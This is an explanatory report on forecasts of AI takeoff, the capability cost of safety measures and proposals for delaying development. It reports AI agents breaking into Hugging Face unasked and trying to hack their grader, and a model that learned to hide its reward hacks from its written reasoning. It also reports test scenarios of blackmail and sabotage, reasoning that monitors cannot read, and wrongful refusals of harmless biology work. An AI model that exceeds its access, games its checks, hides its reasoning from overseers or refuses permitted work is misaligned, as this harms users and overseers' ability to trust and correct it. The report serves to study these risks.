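Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the staff reports. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. This figure excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave.

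Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, and its findings are not evidence about whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly become better than experts at law, medicine or management. People who expect a slow takeoff often think that step will need data that is hard to collect, and the forecast of TED-AI before 2028 depends on their being wrong.

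In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, benchmarks imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If task lengths in real work doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizon, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lags behind benchmarks by about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, at least at OpenAI, which would make the lag longer.

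Other observers took positions in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo estimated a chance above 50 percent that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while his opponent, the AI researcher Ege Erdil, estimated about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both agreed that even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

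### Christiano's forecast and the old dispute

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He gave this estimate in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), shortly after joining OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He also put the risk of AI taking over within the year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed.

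His main reason is that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI development. In passages quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects this to rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of AI research labor. He also thinks slowing down partway through would be difficult, because AI companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing the models or the methods behind them.

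In 2018 Christiano argued that before any extremely powerful AI, there would be a slightly worse one that transformed the world almost as much. The first half of that prediction has held up well, as AI has progressed through a series of small improvements. If such improvements now lead to superintelligence, it will not have come from a sudden jump by an obscure project, as Yudkowsky once imagined.

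The second half would almost certainly fail if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027, because the 10 percent growth that Christiano expected first would have to come extremely quickly.

Takeoff might still be either slow or fast by his output test. If output doubled during 2028, a slow takeoff would require it to have doubled over 2024 to 2027 as well. After three years of growth at 3 percent, output would have to grow 83 percent in 2027 to meet that condition, and without such a jump takeoff would be fast. If a shortage of factories instead held output growth to 19 percent a year from 2029 to 2032, and output first doubled in a single year in 2033, takeoff would be slow, because output would already have doubled over the previous four years.

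If takeoff is gradual but this fast, Christiano would therefore be right that AI develops in small steps, and Yudkowsky would be right that the world changes little beforehand. Their dispute would also be much less important, because people hoped a gradual takeoff would give them time to notice and fix problems, and a series of small steps that takes only a year gives them little. Christiano had allowed for this possibility. In his example of ever-shorter doublings, all the doublings after the first fit within a year.

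### A year of progress in five weeks

Scientists at the leading companies have given similar warnings. In September 2026 a group that included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They wrote that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They also warned that governments and institutions would have little time to prepare or respond, according to the Axios news report *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026).

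The Chinese journalist 董 (Dong), in *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, describes the calculation behind the most striking scenario in Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The paper assumes that AI does all AI research. It estimates r, the returns to software research, from three areas of AI, and the central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stay that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

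The result depends on r staying above one, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated it at only about one. The paper describes an explosion as far from certain and lists limited computing power, diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs as obstacles that could prevent it. It warns mainly about what happens if none of them does, because by then it may be too late to act.

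### People and institutions as the limit

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published the same day as the AI Futures Project's November forecast, argues that the speed at which AI transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast AI itself improves. Two of the three had compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

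In medicine, one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think people should ask how to make testing faster, rather than assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that nothing can change.

Much of this is compatible with a very fast takeoff in AI's abilities. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while hospitals, courts and schools worked much as they do now. But slow change in society gives only limited protection if, as Kokotajlo argued, people could lose control of AI before it has much effect on the economy.

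Kapoor and colleagues disagree more directly with the forecasters about research itself. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That is good evidence that SAR had not arrived, though not that it is far away. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. If AI keeps failing this test while its benchmark scores rise, the forecasts for 2027 will look much less plausible.

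### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

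| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
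| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which is one reason the forecasts were too low.

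This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses fast progress as hype. It also favors forecasters who took the recent trend seriously, including the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Todd counts among the most accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

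This forecasting record is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Forecasters did well on benchmarks and revenue by extending a trend while people still did most of the research. A fast takeoff would break that trend, and success at extending trends doesn't show that someone can predict when they will change. The many errors in Todd's comparison also share a cause, the faster progress since 2024, so they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated its forecasters are, and that no independent researchers have validated its most influential models.

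The speedup that AI gives to AI research is the closest thing to a test of takeoff forecasts, and forecasters have predicted it poorly. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project lowered its expectations for this speedup, and within a year METR's estimate was far above them. Either the project misjudged the feedback that drives takeoff, even over three months, or METR is wrong and the project's new dates are based on a mistaken estimate.

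Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue are also little help in predicting how governments and the public will react. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. The successful technical predictions included chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason and the size of the largest training run in 2024. The political, geopolitical and cultural predictions matter more now because whether companies or governments slow AI down depends on politics.

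Deliberate delays would also make the November forecasts hard to score. If companies postpone training runs and SAR has not arrived by the end of 2027, it may be impossible to tell whether the forecasters were wrong or the delays held SAR back.

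## Experiments on what safety measures cost in capability

A safety measure can unintentionally slow AI development by making a model less capable or by taking up chips and researchers' time. Researchers call these losses the alignment tax. A high tax slows any developer that adopts the measure, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it. A measure with almost no tax is easy to adopt but has little direct effect on takeoff speed.

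### Training on human feedback

The alignment tax first drew wide attention in 2022, when OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a small version, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training made the models worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a text and translating French into English. OpenAI reversed much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, which was predicting ordinary text. For the largest model, the new training took about 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3 had. The same year, Anthropic found that this kind of training made its small models less capable but not its larger ones.

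*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different models, but it still left a slight loss.

InstructGPT lost some ability as measured by standard tests, but it was far better than the model it replaced at doing what customers wanted, so OpenAI had good reason to use the method. A loss of ability slows a developer only if the developer needs that ability.

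### Lost reasoning ability

Researchers have measured larger losses in reasoning, an ability that AI research does need. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied two models, DeepSeek-32B and LIMO, that had become less safe when they learned to reason. The researchers trained them further on examples of safe behavior. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of blunt refusals, cut accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.16 points in the first model and 14.64 in the second. SafeChain, a dataset whose examples reason about safety at more length, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

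*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax by comparing a model with itself before safety training:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

The choice of baseline matters when comparing studies. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports large gains in reasoning accuracy, but relative to models that had already been through ordinary safety training. The researchers suspected that much of the loss in reasoning ability came from safety examples written by people or other models, in a style unlike the target model's own. When they rewrote the examples to match the target model, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 percent higher than after ordinary training on the DirectRefusal dataset, and 21.2 percent higher with another dataset. The more the examples differed from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability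 it lost. Part of the loss therefore came from poor training data, and developers can avoid that part. Because the baseline models had already had safety training, the gains don't show that the loss was eliminated.

A company facing a 15-point loss can also easily avoid it in its own research by selling the safety-trained version and keeping the stronger one for internal use. Takeoff would then be no slower, and the less safe model would be doing the work that most affects its speed.

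### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. They used a list of blocked terms to flag suspicious documents, then had a small language model review those documents so that ordinary biology could stay in. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

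Filtering pretraining data is useful mainly because it is hard to undo. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a few hundred steps of further training can restore abilities that a developer tried to remove after pretraining, while undoing a data filter takes orders of magnitude more computation. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.

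Filtering may have greater drawbacks for a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. Filtering also seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, according to the report. Developers can keep more of the useful material by removing individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents, as researchers did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

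The token-filtering study found that a developer could add the removed knowledge back fairly efficiently and offer the full model only to trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in one part of the network during training. The developer can keep one copy of the model whole and delete that part from another, so a single training run produces both. The researchers tried this only on models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

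Removing knowledge of biological weapons should hardly affect how well a model does AI research, so the small loss of capability is little evidence of how safety measures affect takeoff speed. Removing a model's knowledge of machine learning would affect takeoff much more, but it would also remove one of the abilities companies most want.

### Misuse filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects figures on the overhead of such filters. Anthropic tested its filters on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Claude also refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, and running the filters took 23.7 percent more computation. The researchers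 estimated the added computation by sampling 1,000 real exchanges and counting how much text the filters would have to read and write (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

A 23.7 percent overhead means the same chips can serve about 19 percent fewer requests. Anthropic later reduced the overhead to roughly 1 percent on Claude Opus 4 traffic. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's filters blocked 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

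A common way to save computation is to check every exchange with a filter that uses little computation, then run a more demanding one only on exchanges flagged as suspicious. If the second filter needs a quarter as much computation as the main model but checks only 2 percent of the traffic, it adds 0.5 percent to the total. However, it can't catch anything the first filter misses. Monitoring AI agents can take more computation. OpenAI looks for signs of misalignment in all of the work that its Astra model does with software tools for outside customers, and describes the computation required as significant.

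Safety measures also hinder some users much more than averages over all traffic indicate. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often Claude models refused even to assess a biological sequence.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8 percent | 37.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 percent | 0 percent |

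A biologist using Sonnet 5 would have lost more than a third of this harmless work to wrongful refusals. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins with about a sixth as many wrongful refusals, so most of Sonnet 5's wrongful refusals added very little safety. They hinder biologists, though, and would barely affect an AI company's own research.

### The price of readable reasoning

The clearest way to measure how much capability a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable would be to train the same model twice on the same number of chips, once with written reasoning and once with hidden reasoning. Doing this with a leading model would be very expensive, and the evidence so far is indirect.

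*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared how capable small models were with how much an observer could learn from their written reasoning, and found a weak and inconsistent relationship. In mathematics, for example, more capable versions were easier to monitor for one model but harder for another. After training to follow instructions, one model was especially easy to monitor but performed substantially worse at its tasks. These results suggest that developers can't count on reasoning becoming easier to monitor as models improve, though they don't measure how much capability developers would lose by making it so.

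The reasoning of some leading models is already becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth to do some of its reasoning without writing it out, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Recurrent depth worried safety researchers, and OpenAI presumably expected some benefit from using it, but nobody outside the company knows how much capability OpenAI would lose without it.

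### Google's accidental penalty

A safety measure can also seem harmless to capability because the loss appears later. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly affecting the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

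During training, the model used words related to hacking 61 percent less often, but features of its answers that usually indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave more hacks out of its reasoning.

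If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of shortcuts, a model that took 1,000 at the start would take 1,260 at the end. The number it took silently would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459. A developer who counted only suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The penalty needed hardly any extra computation and looked successful on a simple measure of safety. But developers use written reasoning to decide whether a model is safe to release, or whether it can do research with less supervision. Once training has taught a model to leave its shortcuts out of that reasoning, developers must either spend time finding other evidence or rely on misleading evidence. If they don't notice the problem, their misplaced trust in the model can speed up takeoff. Google cites the result in explaining why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

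### Alignment training that carries over

Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it trained Claude on scenarios that resembled a safety test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional situations in which Claude could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model trained before Anthropic published the test.

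Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very similar to those in the test. Misbehavior fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. But training directly on such scenarios did not improve the model's behavior on separate audits. The researchers considered this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

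The most effective training data was conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The test is quite different, because Claude faces the dilemma itself and has to act. The advice data reduced misbehavior by the same amount with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehavior was 19 percent.

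In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results.

These results show that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but often doesn't. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets and found large differences between them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that identical alignment training can produce different values in two models, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.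 A developer therefore can't judge a training method by its examples alone.

The advice data came to about three million tokens, while companies use trillions in pretraining. The research needed to find a dataset that works is a larger burden, but AI is starting to reduce it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

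Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes the fixes as causing no loss of capability, while the paper itself says only that they largely preserved it. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests can measure. If AI makes those problems easy to fix, the problems that nobody knows how to test for will make up a growing share of the alignment tax.

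### From one model's cost to the pace of the field

An experiment can show what a developer gives up by using a particular safety measure on a particular model, but estimating how much that slows research takes further assumptions. Suppose a company runs misuse filters or similar monitors on all of its research computing, and that software progress is proportional to research compute to the power of 0.45, as in Tadepalli's formula. If the company keeps the same researchers and chips, an overhead of 23.7 percent slows progress by about 9 percent, or roughly a month per year. An overhead of 1 percent slows it by less than two days per year. The real delay would be smaller if only some of the chips run AI models that need monitoring, and larger if AIs do much of the research, because the overhead would also reduce how many of them the company could run.

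Lost points on a reasoning test are harder to convert into time. To learn how much a 15-point loss matters, researchers would have to give the original model and the safety-trained one the same AI research tasks and compare their progress.

The effect on the whole field also depends on whether competitors adopt safety measures that reduce capability too, and the same reduction can matter more at one company than at another. Google's October report found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, while METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Making the models that do research less capable should therefore slow Anthropic more than Google.

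Published results probably understate how much capability is lost to safety measures. Researchers have good reasons to publish methods that reduce the loss, and companies rarely try measures that would obviously cause a large one. A constant loss would slow a software explosion without stopping it, but companies usually accept even a constant loss only when it is small. The measures they adopt willingly therefore mostly leave their speed almost unchanged, and anyone who wants a slower takeoff will probably have to ask for a delay directly.

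## Delays adopted or proposed, and how much time they would buy

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They wanted an international effort because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

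*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28. The count later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The letter's title popularized the term "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when developers build AI of a given capability. Companies have since adopted a few delays, and researchers have proposed many more, some of which would buy a hundred times as much time as others.

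### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

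Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Using them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that because today's models give researchers plenty to study, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

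He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Coordination between companies will need government support, partly because some forms of it are legally difficult.

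The second essay, in November, was about legislation. Amodei called for risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. He also called for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a matter of degree. At one extreme, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, which he thinks no company should allow, a model could build its successor, and that successor the next one, without any person intervening in the work or understanding it.

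Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic's voluntary version of this wait is 14 days.

### Where each rule acts

| Rule | What it restricts | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All work that makes frontier models more capable | Serve customers with existing models |
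| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | The chips left over for capability research | Use its newest model for research |
| Cap on research compute | The chips used for capability research | Divide its other chips as it likes |
| Waiting period | Use of the newest model in research | Do research with older models |
| Risk limit judged by safety cases | Whatever assessors consider too dangerous | Anything they consider safe enough |

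The AI Futures Project published four options a week after the letter. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap. A pause is simple to enforce because the government could require companies to use all their chips to serve customers.

Another option would reserve, for example, 70 percent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research.

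The minimum for customers matters because a minimum for safety might not delay AI by itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra chips for safety from its customers, AI reaches every level of capability on the same date as before. The dates change only if the company takes some chips from capability research.

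Third, a company could automate its research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also postpone when a model with the ability to sabotage research, or to align its successor with its own goals, could first do so. The fourth option is the limit on each company's total risk, which Lifland and colleagues consider best in principle but hardest to apply well.

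### The estimates

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers training delays and waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers a cap.

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | All other research continues | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
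| 14-day waiting period | The company keeps it up throughout takeoff | SAR: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | SAR: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5 to 5 months |
| Capability research limited to 15 percent of computing power | It starts in January 2027 | Intelligence explosion: about a year |

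The figures for the training delay and the waiting periods are medians of wide ranges. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day wait would cover every small improvement. Larsen and Dean describe their figure of one year as a rough estimate.

### Why six weeks becomes three days

A company can keep improving its algorithms while a training run is delayed. By January, Anthropic will know how to train a better model than it could have in November, so it will make up much of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this unused progress a software overhang. The overhang can cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, and somebody could steal the improved algorithms before then.

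Anthropic's delay might buy slightly more time because staff moves could also slow capability research, even while the chips keep running. The company has moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to other work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

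A waiting period applies to every new model. During the wait, the company can still use its older models, so it loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, the company does as much research in a 14-day wait as it could have done in 12.7 days with the new model, so it loses 1.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses seven days.

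Adding up many small improvements gives a simple approximation, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

total delay ≈ length of the wait × ln(final research speed / starting research speed)

The company has lost one waiting period by the time research is 2.7 times as fast as when the rule began, and two by the time it is 7.4 times as fast. The estimates for a 14-day wait fit this pattern, with a delay of one waiting period by SAR and two by TED-AI. The delays from a 60- to 90-day wait are somewhat shorter in proportion to the wait, as expected, because the formula overstates the effect of long waits. The formula also shows why a waiting period causes little delay until AI is speeding up research a great deal.

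A cap on research compute slows research from the first day. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 66 percent of its computing power for capability research. A 15 percent cap would leave it with 23 percent of its former research chips. Research compute has an exponent of 0.45 in the formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, so the same researchers would make progress about half as fast (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52). An intelligence explosion that would have been a year away would be about two years away, which matches the estimate in the table.

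The effect of a cap grows as AI takes over the research, because the AIs doing it run on the capped chips too. If AI did all the work, the company would lose labor and experiments in the same proportion, and progress would fall to 23 percent of its former speed. Tadepalli also thinks regulators should limit research compute, because much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from using more chips for research.

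All of these estimates come from one group, so they could easily share the same mistakes. In August the group's model gave almost no probability to the research speedup that its forecasters later inferred from METR's report. The order of the estimates is probably more reliable than the exact numbers, since an error about how soon SAR will arrive would affect all of them. But an error about chips could also change the order. If AI researchers learn to make progress with far fewer experiments, a cap would buy much less than a year, while a waiting period would still keep the best model out of the research.

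### Checking how a company uses its chips

Lifland and colleagues want companies to start by publishing how they use their computing power and letting outsiders check the figures. They call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. In Dean and Larsen's version (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026), a company logs every job that runs on its chips, then uses people and AI to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. Each report also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capability research, so readers can judge whether the labels are fair.

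Almost any rule short of switching off the chips needs a check like this. A company could break a waiting period by running its new model on chips the auditor doesn't know about. It could also do the research with its own public product, or a competitor's, and then use the results internally.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not be good enough once companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent for capability research, which is 40 percent more than the rule allows. The auditor would also need much better access than METR got at Anthropic, which dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power.

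### Delays to release and delays to development

Governments and companies have so far delayed releases more than development. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes this arrangement as licensing in practice, although President Trump's June executive order on AI had called only for a voluntary framework.

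Just before the withdrawal, Amodei argued that the order should go further and require tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

Withholding a model from customers does little to slow takeoff if its developer can still use it for research. It may even speed research up slightly if the developer moves chips from customers to experiments. It also slows progress in some ways, because the company earns less money for new chips and competitors have a weaker public model to copy. The main benefit of withholding a model is less misuse.

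Some pauses in development followed accidents. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kahn (2026). It later had to pause again and canceled a release over safety concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called temporary changes of pace a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's training delay was different because no incident caused it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay is therefore partly conditional, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition.

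### Safety cases or compute caps

Amodei wants the government to be able to block training, internal use or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk. This would delay a model that reached a certain level of capability until its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland thinks the government should have this power, but would rather slow development with a fixed cap on research compute.

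If each model were judged separately, companies could continue work that was safe and would have a commercial reason to choose safer methods. Researchers could also use capable models that passed the test to study safety. A cap, by contrast, slows useful and dangerous capability research equally, and a company that obeys it can still train a badly misaligned model later.

Nobody can measure the risk well yet. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Given the same evidence, a strict assessor might stop nearly all development, while a lenient one might allow everything. The length of the delay would then depend mostly on who the assessor was, and companies and officials would have strong reasons to influence that choice. Safety cases could also stop one company but not another, or stop a company one week and let it continue the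 next.

A cap is therefore better for anyone who wants a predictable delay soon, but it cannot replace a judgment about whether a particular model is safe. The two rules could also work together, with a cap that applies all the time and a safety case required before especially dangerous steps.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using dangerous new models internally than make them shift computing power away from AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a reply from the AI Futures Project, rates caps on research computing power as about equally good or slightly better. It recommends using both if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period before internal use has more effect later.

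### A bill in California

On December 8, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that would both limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research and make them wait before using new models in that research. Both rules would start on April 1, 2027. They would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year. The bill doesn't yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

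In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill could buy about a year if things go very well. They support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They also describe a serious loophole. Both rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, so a company could train a smaller model with the latest algorithms and use it at once. That model may already outperform the larger but older models that have completed the wait of several months.

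The bill might also come too late. Kokotajlo's median date for SAR is May 2027, about a month after the rules would start, and the bill doesn't require independent checks of companies' reports until October 2028. If he is right, most of the takeoff that the rules are meant to slow could be over before anyone checks whether companies obeyed them.

### Whether China would catch up

If American companies slow down, Chinese companies may overtake them. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop development altogether, since he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

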